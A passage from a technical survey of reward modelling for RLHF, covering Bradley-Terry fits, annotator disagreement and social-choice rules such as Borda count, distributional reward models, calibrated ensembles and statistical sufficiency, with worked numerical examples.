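| 0 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 100 | 56% | 56% | 62% |

The true figure for A over B is 80% in every row. More data would not bring the estimates together, because each one is already the best fit to its own mix of pairs. Developers therefore determine which errors the reward model will make when they choose which pairs to show annotators.

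The KL divergence also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is 1.18 when the true choice probability is 60% and the model predicts 99%, but only 0.46 when those two numbers are swapped. A model that cannot fit every pair exactly therefore tends to predict probabilities too close to 50% for one-sided pairs, because fitting them better would make its predictions for close pairs too extreme.

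### Margins and connectivity

Even when suitable scores exist, developers have to estimate them from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that affect how well this works, one of which is the size of the true margin between two responses' scores. If the error in the estimated margin is smaller than the true margin, the responses are ranked correctly, so widely separated responses are easy to rank even with rough estimates.

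The other is connectivity, or how well the compared pairs link all the responses. Suppose nine responses are about equally good and we have 360 comparisons to make. If we spread them evenly over all 36 pairs, the standard error of the margin between any two responses is about 0.30. If we arrange the responses in a chain and compare only neighbors, 45 times each, the standard error is still about 0.30 between neighbors, but it is 0.84 between the two ends because the errors add up along the chain.

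Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to networks. They consider two score functions that the network could represent and ask how much they disagree about the margins of compared pairs, relative to how much they differ over all the responses of interest. Connectivity, λ, is the smallest value of this ratio. If it is close to zero, two very different reward models can fit the comparisons almost equally well. Their Theorem 6.8 combines connectivity with margins to give a lower limit on accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. For any threshold k,

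$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; P\big(|\text{true margin}| \geq k\big) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem assumes that true scores exist and that the network can represent them.

They tested these predictions on artificial data, where the true scores are known. The task had 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a response, and a small network generated the true scores. They trained a second network of the same design on simulated comparisons.

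In one experiment on margins, the true scores were spaced evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. When trained on few comparisons, the network ranked responses much more accurately with the even spacing, but this advantage shrank as the data grew. Accuracy improved most on the pairs whose scores had originally been closest.

To study connectivity, the simulations varied which responses tended to appear as rejected. Connectivity fell when the rejected responses were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing responses to maximize connectivity helped when the true margins were large, but had no effect when they were so small that the simulated labels were mostly noise.

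Developers can calculate connectivity for their own data, but Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to improve it in practice. Developers also can't easily measure the true margins, because these depend on the scores they are trying to learn. Lin and colleagues use a trained reward model's margins as a substitute and discard the comparisons with the smallest ones. To check these margins, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest.

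Lin and colleagues report that training the reward model only on the remaining comparisons improved policies. But the method removes pairs on which people disagree along with mislabeled pairs, and it uses one reward model to select the training data for the next.

Sun and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. They conclude from their own theorem that annotators should compare responses fairly close in score, because margins are hard to estimate when choice probabilities are near 0 or 1. The information one comparison gives about a margin is proportional to p(1 − p), so a comparison between equally good responses gives about 5.5 times as much as one between responses with a margin of 3. The two recommendations have different aims, since large margins make it easier to get the order right and close comparisons make it easier to measure how far apart two responses are.

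### Classification and regression as alternatives

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method that ignores which responses were compared with each other. They label every preferred response "win" and every rejected response "loss", then train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and response. The score is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning.

For the 8-8-6 table, A wins 70% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 30%, so the classifier's scores would be 0.85, 0 and −0.85. These are in the same order as the Bradley-Terry scores but further apart. The two methods can give different orders if responses face different opponents, because the classifier treats an excellent answer that lost to a better one as a loser and a poor answer that beat a worse one as a winner. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses'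 scores.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used existing reward models to simulate annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They tested each trained reward model by using it to select the best of 500 responses to each prompt, then checking the simulated annotator's score for that response. The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

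Real data may well fall in the range that favors classifiers. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every disagreement came from a mistake and all pairs were equally hard, about 16% of the labels would be wrong. However, the simulated annotators' errors depended only on the gap between two scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, so the experiment doesn't include shared biases or genuine disagreements. The reward models were also small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input, whereas developers of large reward models usually train the whole language model.

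For regression, annotators rate each response on a scale, and the network learns to predict the rating by minimizing the squared error. Before Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2-Preference, it was difficult to compare regression fairly with Bradley-Terry because public datasets didn't contain both ratings and preferences for the same responses. In their data, annotators rated two responses separately and then said which was better and by how much. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair, and 6,766 pairs remained for training after filtering. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench.

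| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with a margin term | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry with the loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry version trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, too little to matter on a test with 2,985 items. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than using all the information in the labels. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ignored the recorded strength, did worse. But the version with a margin term used the strength and did no better than the ordinary one.

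The gain from combining the methods suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-level rating scale can't express these small differences. Regression scores, however, have a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful, so developers can use them to discard every response below a certain standard. Bradley-Terry scores don't allow this.

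### When the right order is enough

The classifier's success supports Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. But they tested their reward models only by using them to pick the best of several responses, which depends only on the order, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the size of the margins matters in other uses.

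It does matter when developers train a policy with the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a good answer, a mediocre one or a harmful one, and β is 1. Two reward models rank the answers identically:

| | Good | Mediocre | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from model 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ideal policy for model 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Scores from model 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −10 |
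| Ideal policy for model 2 | 52% | 48% | Under 0.1% |

Either model would pick the good answer from a set containing all three, but only one of the policies trained on their scores would still regularly give harmful answers. Developers adjust β, which can correct for scores that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but no value of β would make these two policies the same.

The size of the margins appears explicitly in the loss that Cohere used to train Command A's policy. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

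$$\left( \big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \beta\left( \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \right) \right)^{2}$$

It is zero only when the policy has shifted its preference between the two responses by exactly the margin divided by β. The spread of the scores can also affect training, even though spreading them out leaves their order unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that rewards that vary more between responses are more effective for teaching a language model.

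### How developers judge a fit

Developers usually check held-out accuracy first, which is the share of comparisons outside the training data in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Disagreement among annotators limits how high this accuracy can go. In the 8-8-6 table, the order A, B, C agrees with 22 of the 30 choices, or 73%, and no other order does better. On such data, 73% is therefore the highest accuracy to expect from a reward model. If a model reaches 90% on its training data, it has probably memorized some of the labels.

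Held-out comparisons from the same dataset also share its prompts, writing style and annotation rules. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well accuracy carries over to other datasets. They trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones and measured the improvement over the weaker model. In one case, a model trained on a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic beat the weaker model that labelled its data by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 on another safety dataset.

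Adding a penalty that kept the strong model's internal representations close to their original state improved the transfer overall, but not in every case. One model trained with this penalty on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 0.33 points above its teacher on HelpSteer3 but 2.61 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The study used labels from weaker models, so the numbers may not apply to reward models trained on human labels. But it shows that a good score on held-out data from one source does not guarantee a good score on data from another.

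Calibration measures whether the margins are the right size, which accuracy does not. A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts a 75% chance of one response winning, annotators choose that response about 75% of the time. The fit to the 8-8-6 table gets the order right but is badly calibrated for A and C, predicting 76% when the true figure is 60%. Checking each pair separately requires many labels per pair, so in practice developers group pairs with similar predictions. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel within a group.

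Lin and colleagues report that their filtered data improved "calibrated accuracy", which is the accuracy expected from a model's own margins under the Bradley-Terry formula. This number could rise just because the model became more confident, so it is informative only alongside the model's actual accuracy.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the other benchmarks variously improved, worsened or stayed the same. A lack of variety among the models may partly explain this, because 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. The study also compared one 27-billion-parameter model with several variants that used modified loss functions, and each variant had a lower average score than the original.

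A benchmark's results also depend on who supplied its labels. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with an earlier Skywork model on the hardest conversational questions in RewardBench. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on questions where people had supplied the correct answers, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. This may be because the Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgments. If so, part of its lead reflects agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

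The most important test of a reward model is whether it leads to a better policy, and benchmark scores predict that poorly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites several studies that found only a weak relationship between RewardBench scores and performance in later use, and in some cases an inverse one.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with two algorithms, using the same reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench. They tested the results on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult requests. The original model scored 55.7, and proximal policy optimization raised this to 58.6. REINFORCE raised it to 85.0, using a simpler method that compared each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

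## One score for annotators who disagree

An annotator's choice depends on more than the prompt and response that a reward model takes as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call everything else that affects the label "hidden context". The most important part is who the annotator is, but it also includes the instructions the annotator was following, facts available to the annotator but not to the network, and momentary inconsistency.

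The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers have high incomes, most of the feedback will favor leaving the information out. Suppose including it is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Including it is then worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model scores it lower than leaving it out. A reward model that received the student's income as an input could learn both preferences.

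### The fit ranks responses by Borda count

Hidden context usually produces choice probabilities that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank responses by their Borda counts, or average win rates. Their theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, each response has its own score, and a small penalty keeps the scores finite.

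The proof uses the fact that, without the penalty, the fitted model gives each response as many expected wins as it actually had. When responses face the same opponents, a higher score means a higher expected win rate, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The penalty doesn't change this order. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between expected and actual wins back to Zermelo.

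Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.15 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.68 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.84 |

A wins every head-to-head vote, but the reward model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, but 55% actually prefer A. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and scores in the order A, B, C would agree with all of them.

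As with near-duplicates, the order depends on the mix of responses in the pool. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count as a response's chance of beating an opponent drawn from whatever distribution the compared responses come from. B leads in this example only because it always beats C. If C makes up less than 10% of the responses drawn, A comes first.

Borda count and majority rule agree on any prompt with only two responses. But the network gives similar responses similar scores, so it still averages over opponents from other prompts.

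### Broad acceptability or majority support

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on what the score is for. Every annotator ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. The usual complaint is that Borda count favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

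*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with favorite colors. Two of five people rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. Red gets seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two. Borda count therefore selects red, although three of the five like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive. But red is nobody's last choice, and choosing blue would give two people the color they like least.

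A stronger objection is that Borda count estimates how much people care about the difference between two answers from where they rank other options, which may have little to do with the choice. The 45% who rank B above C and C above A are counted as caring more about the difference between A and B than the 55% who rank A just above B. That is reasonable if C is a typical answer, but much less so if C is in the pool only because the language model happened to write it.

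Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, the average win rates would become 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, so A would come first.

Neither Borda count nor majority rule protects a minority with a lot at stake. The Pell Grant example has only two options, so both rules ignore how much each person has at stake. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard fit favors the majority's option however much the minority loses.

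Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The standard fit ranks them correctly if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the Pell Grant example, where income changes the value of one answer far more than the other.

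The size of the loss depends on the setup. According to the survey, if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula and developers remove the drift penalty, the best response can be several times as beneficial on average as the one the policy gives. This worst-case ratio grows as annotators distinguish more sharply between responses, and no method that collects one comparison per annotator can avoid such losses entirely. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by contrast, finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. A mismatch between the two distributions causes moderate losses unless it is extreme.

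An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives implement a voting rule even when designers mean to stay neutral. A developer who chooses the loss and the comparison pairs is therefore also choosing between A and B, even without having considered that choice.

### When the majority's choice comes first

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and a method that always ranks such a response first is Condorcet consistent. A method is pairwise majority consistent if it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majority preferences form a consistent ranking. In the 55/45 example, A is the Condorcet winner but the standard fit does not rank it first, so the fit has neither property.

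In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that it passes both if every pair of responses has exactly one label. They consider this condition realistic because a second label would double the cost of annotation, and they offer the result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

The result follows from the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, each recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it won. A response that won all of them has the highest count.

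But the "majority" for each pair is then a single annotator. If a different, randomly chosen member of the 55/45 population labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25%. B therefore comes first more often than A under the theorem. If one annotator ranks all three responses instead, A comes first 55% of the time. But a reward model that treats many similar prompts alike will pool their labels, and the pooled win rates are again 55%, 55% and 100%.

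The theorem thus shows that the scores follow the recorded labels, which is a weaker result than showing that they follow the majority of annotators. It does little to explain why RLHF succeeds where annotators disagree.

For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues also suggest replacing those labels with one majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two majority votes, B one and C none, so A comes first. The survey reports that many prominent developers already reduce votes to majority labels and treat the minority's votes as noise. Majority labels guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, but a 55% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the data no longer shows that nearly half of annotators rank A last.

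Developers may not want a policy that always chooses the same response. Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a fair policy could give that response 60% of the time and the other 40%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly proposes that a policy should reflect, at least weakly, each group's share of the population.

### Networks can reverse a unanimous preference

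If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. This holds when the fit gives each response its own score and every annotator has a consistent ranking. A reward model, however, calculates all its scores with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the fitted scores can reverse even a unanimous preference.

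Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate the problem with a single annotator who cares ten times as much about politeness as about detail. Answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B. Answer C has 0.01 more units of politeness than B and 0.01 fewer units of detail. The annotator prefers A to C and C to B. If the size of the weights is limited, the fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because A differs from the other two mostly in detail and widening those margins lowers the loss most. C then scores below B, even though the annotator prefers C.

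With several annotators, the same thing can happen without an explicit limit. When they disagree, the loss penalizes large margins, which restricts the weights in a similar way. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence, and they can outweigh a small difference that everyone agrees on.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They also prove that unanimity holds for weighted sums of features if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly and all the differences are the same size. Developers can equalize the sizes by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Evening out the directions may require reweighting comparisons or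 collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave the details to future work.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reweighted loss restores unanimity, but they also show that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the paper as showing that the loss can enforce both. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If annotators fall into two groups with different priorities, it requires the reward to follow the larger group entirely, and to switch completely when that group's share drops from 51% to 49%.

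The counterexamples use data constructed for the purpose, so we can't infer from them how often trained reward models reverse unanimous preferences. The theorems also don't cover retraining the features along with the final layer, which developers usually do.

The results above are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Labels | Reward function | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
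| Siththaranjan and colleagues | True choice probabilities, every pair equally often | Separate score for each response | Borda order |
| Xiao and colleagues, one label | Exactly one for every pair | Separate score for each response | A response that wins all its recorded comparisons comes first |
| Xiao and colleagues, majority labels | Every annotator's ranking, reduced to majority votes | Separate score for each response | The Condorcet winner comes first |
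| *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* | Every annotator on every pair | Weighted sum of features | Even unanimity can fail |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | Every annotator, evenly spread differences of equal size | Weighted sum of features | Unanimity holds, but majority consistency can fail |

### Pairwise votes don't reveal the mix of annotators

Developers might hope to recover the different types of annotator from the comparisons and then decide how to treat each one. Binary comparisons generally don't contain enough information for this. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair among three responses. Here are three populations that would produce those votes:

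| | Half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A | Half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B | Everyone picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each pair | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Favorite of the three (A, B, C) | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% | 33% each |
| Of those who choose A over B, share who also choose B over C | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If each annotator judges only one pair, even unlimited data can't distinguish these populations. The difference matters because everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, while nobody in the third has a preference.

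The other two rows show what richer data would add. Asking for the best of three responses separates the populations, and so does asking for a full ranking. Two comparisons also work if the dataset records that the same person made both. Halpern and colleagues cite studies showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of types, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on features of the text. Raheja and Pochhi state that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, but that is too strong if annotator identifiers can link separate comparisons.

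Identifiers have the further advantage of linking choices across prompts. A ranking shows how one person's opinions of a few answers are related, but not whether people who want shorter medical answers also want shorter legal ones. A ranking also loses much of its value if developers split it into pairs and treat each pair as a separate record.

An even vote can also arise because people see no difference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates this from lasting differences between annotators and notes that binary data can mix the two. Letting annotators report ties would help tell the two cases apart. Response times may also help, since according to the survey they can carry information about how strong a preference is.

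### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range is meant to show that hidden context strongly affects how people value the response.

In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, which describe a normal distribution. The predicted chance that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ is the chance that a draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second:

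$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the other version, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores for each response. It adds up the probability of every combination in which the first response scores higher, counting ties as half. Both versions learn by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices, as an ordinary reward model does.

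The researchers first tried the method on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average value still equals its number. An ordinary reward model ranked the options by Borda count instead of average value, as the theorem predicts. The options at 0.9 and 0.4 each win half their comparisons, so they have the same Borda count. The distributional models correctly gave each option above 0.8 a wide range of scores.

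The researchers then used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Training on both halves together turns the annotators' criterion into hidden context. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the normal version, this was 0.89 with the helpfulness data and 0.77 with the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 with the two combined. The corresponding figures for the fixed-score version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

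This mixture of criteria matters for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers, because many of them work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. For a set of these prompts, the researchers paired a safe response with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

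| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
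| Fixed scores, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of the distribution, which the response's score should exceed 99% of the time. A helpful but harmful response has a wide distribution and therefore a low cautious score.

The improvement comes from this caution. When the researchers used the average score, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The best cautious model roughly halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The experiment tested reward models but not policies trained on them, and its hidden context was a known split between two criteria. Developers who know which criterion each annotator used can train separate models and combine them explicitly, so the method is most useful when nobody recorded that information.

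The model also can't tell from an even vote between two responses whether people are indifferent or deeply divided. If the responses have the same mean score, the formula predicts a 50–50 vote whatever their standard deviations, so the model has to infer this from votes on other pairs. It also draws the two scores independently, although the same annotator judges both responses. Its distributions are therefore better suited to flagging responses for closer inspection than to measuring how many people hold each view.

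### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to train several ordinary reward models and give each one a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

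In the 55/45 example, two reward models together are perfectly calibrated. One ranks the responses A, B, C, with a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 0.45. A single reward model can only pick one response in each pair. It does best by matching the majority every time, which leaves gaps of 0.45, 0.45 and 0, or an average squared error of 0.135.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close, with on the order of 1/ε models enough for an average squared error of ε. They also show how to remove models with extreme views, though the guarantee is loose. For one setting of its parameters, it allows the error to rise from 0.01 to about 0.12, nearly as high as the single model's error in the example.

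Their practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model and compare its choices with the annotators' vote shares.
2. Train another model on the remaining gaps between the two.
3. Add it to the ensemble and adjust the weights.
4. Repeat until the ensemble is large enough.

In experiments, the ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model, and their members differed from one another. The method doesn't need annotator identifiers, but it does need estimates of the vote shares, which are poor if each pair has only a few labels.

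Developers would then train a separate policy on each reward model. They could show users several answers, combine the answers into one, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request in proportion to its weight. All of these options cost more than training and running a single policy.

The ensemble's members need not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same votes, so they aim for any calibrated ensemble instead of the true one. The choice of ensemble affects what users see. When annotators split 50–50 on every pair of responses, one calibrated ensemble gives equal weight to the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another gives equal weight to B, A, C and C, A, B. If each policy gives its top-ranked response and the system picks a policy at random, the first ensemble never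 answers with B and the second never answers with A.

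## What the fitted scores keep and what they lose

Statisticians call a summary of a dataset sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about a model's parameters. For example, to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads from 100 tosses, we only need the number of heads, provided that the tosses are independent and the coin stays the same. To check whether the coin stayed the same, we also need the order of the tosses, because 50 heads followed by 50 tails would strongly suggest that it changed. In the Bradley-Terry model, the win totals are a sufficient summary, like the number of heads.

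### Win totals are enough if the model is true

Suppose each response has its own score and we fix the number of comparisons for each pair in advance. In the notation of the section on fitting, with n_ij comparisons, w_ij wins for response i over response j, and strengths π_i = e^(r_i), the probability of the whole table of results is

$$\prod_{i<j} \binom{n_{ij}}{w_{ij}} \frac{\pi_i^{w_{ij}}\,\pi_j^{w_{ji}}}{(\pi_i+\pi_j)^{n_{ij}}} \;=\; \left[\,\prod_{i<j}\binom{n_{ij}}{w_{ij}}\right] \frac{\prod_i \pi_i^{W_i}}{\prod_{i<j}(\pi_i+\pi_j)^{n_{ij}}}$$

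where W_i is response i's total number of wins. Each win contributes one factor of π_i, whichever opponent it came against, and the part in brackets doesn't contain the strengths at all. Two tables with the same win totals therefore give the same scores. If the model is true, knowing who beat whom adds nothing about the scores.

Hamilton and colleagues present a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber that win totals are sufficient only in the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results takes one win from each response and gives it another, so the totals stay the same. If the totals are sufficient, the reversal can't affect any conclusion about the scores. This is only possible if the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Anyone who keeps only the totals is therefore assuming that odds multiply in this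 way, which a cycle would contradict.

### Three tables with the same scores

Here are three possible sets of results, each with ten comparisons per pair. The middle row is the 8-8-6 example from the section on fitting.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Win totals | Loss of the fitted scores | Lowest possible loss | Choices that match the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 14, 10, 6 | 0.619 | 0.615 | 67% |
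| 8 | 8 | 6 | 14, 10, 6 | 0.619 | 0.558 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 14, 10, 6 | 0.619 | 0.224 | 80% |

All three rows give A, B and C scores of 0.576, 0 and −0.576. In the last row, annotators always prefer A to B and B to C but choose C over A 60% of the time, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The fitted scores still predict that annotators will choose A over C 76% of the time.

The usual measures of fit don't reveal the problem. The fitted scores' loss also depends only on the win totals, so it is the same in every row. Accuracy is misleading because it is highest for the table that contradicts the model most. We can detect the mismatch only by comparing the fitted loss with the lowest loss that any set of choice probabilities could achieve, and calculating that minimum requires the full table.

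The full table also allows an exact test of the model. Seven different tables have totals of 14, 10 and 6. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the true scores cancel when we compare the probabilities of these tables, so we can calculate how often each should occur given those totals. The 6-6-8 table should occur 41% of the time and the 10-10-4 table about once in 23,000.

The scores contain even less information than the totals. With ten times as many comparisons, totals of 140, 100 and 60 would give the same scores. But the margin of 0.58 between A and B has a standard error of 0.55 with ten comparisons per pair and 0.17 with 100. Someone who has only the scores can't tell whether that margin is well established or could easily be due to chance.

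### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) measure how much of a set of comparisons the scores leave out, using a method adapted from the Hodge decomposition in geometry and topology. The method starts with one number per pair, such as the share of annotators who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second, so an 8–2 result becomes 0.6. It then finds the scores whose differences match these numbers with the least squared error. The remainder is cyclic, meaning that each response's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others.

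| Results | Observed preference (A over B, B over C, A over C) | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part | Cyclic share of the squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-6-8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.53 | −0.07, −0.07, 0.07 | 3% |
| 8-8-6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.53 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.33 | 44% |
| 10-10-4 | 1, 1, −0.2 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.53 | 0.73, 0.73, −0.73 | 79% |

The part explained by scores is the same in every row, so the three tables differ only in the cyclic part. Another version of the method uses log odds, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but it can't handle the last row without adjustment because a 10–0 result has infinite log odds.

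Jiang and colleagues describe the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. They also separate inconsistencies within triangles from those that appear only around longer loops. In one of their examples, gourmets have no consensus on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then within triangles of similar foods, so the ranking is reliable for comparing the two groups but not for ordering the foods within each.

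Preference datasets for language models rarely allow this analysis because they contain few closed loops, and without loops the cyclic part is always zero. Even when the graph has loops, one label per pair is too coarse. For example, three labels that agree perfectly with the ranking A, B, C each count as 1, but the difference between A and C has to equal the A–B difference plus the B–C difference, so 11% of the sum of squares ends up in the cyclic part.

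### Linear and neural reward models

A linear reward model calculates each score as a weighted sum of features of the text. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting one amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. With weights η and features φ, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\eta) = \eta^{\top} \sum_i \phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) \;-\; \sum_i \log\!\left(e^{\eta^{\top}\phi(x_i,y_i^{+})} + e^{\eta^{\top}\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})}\right)$$

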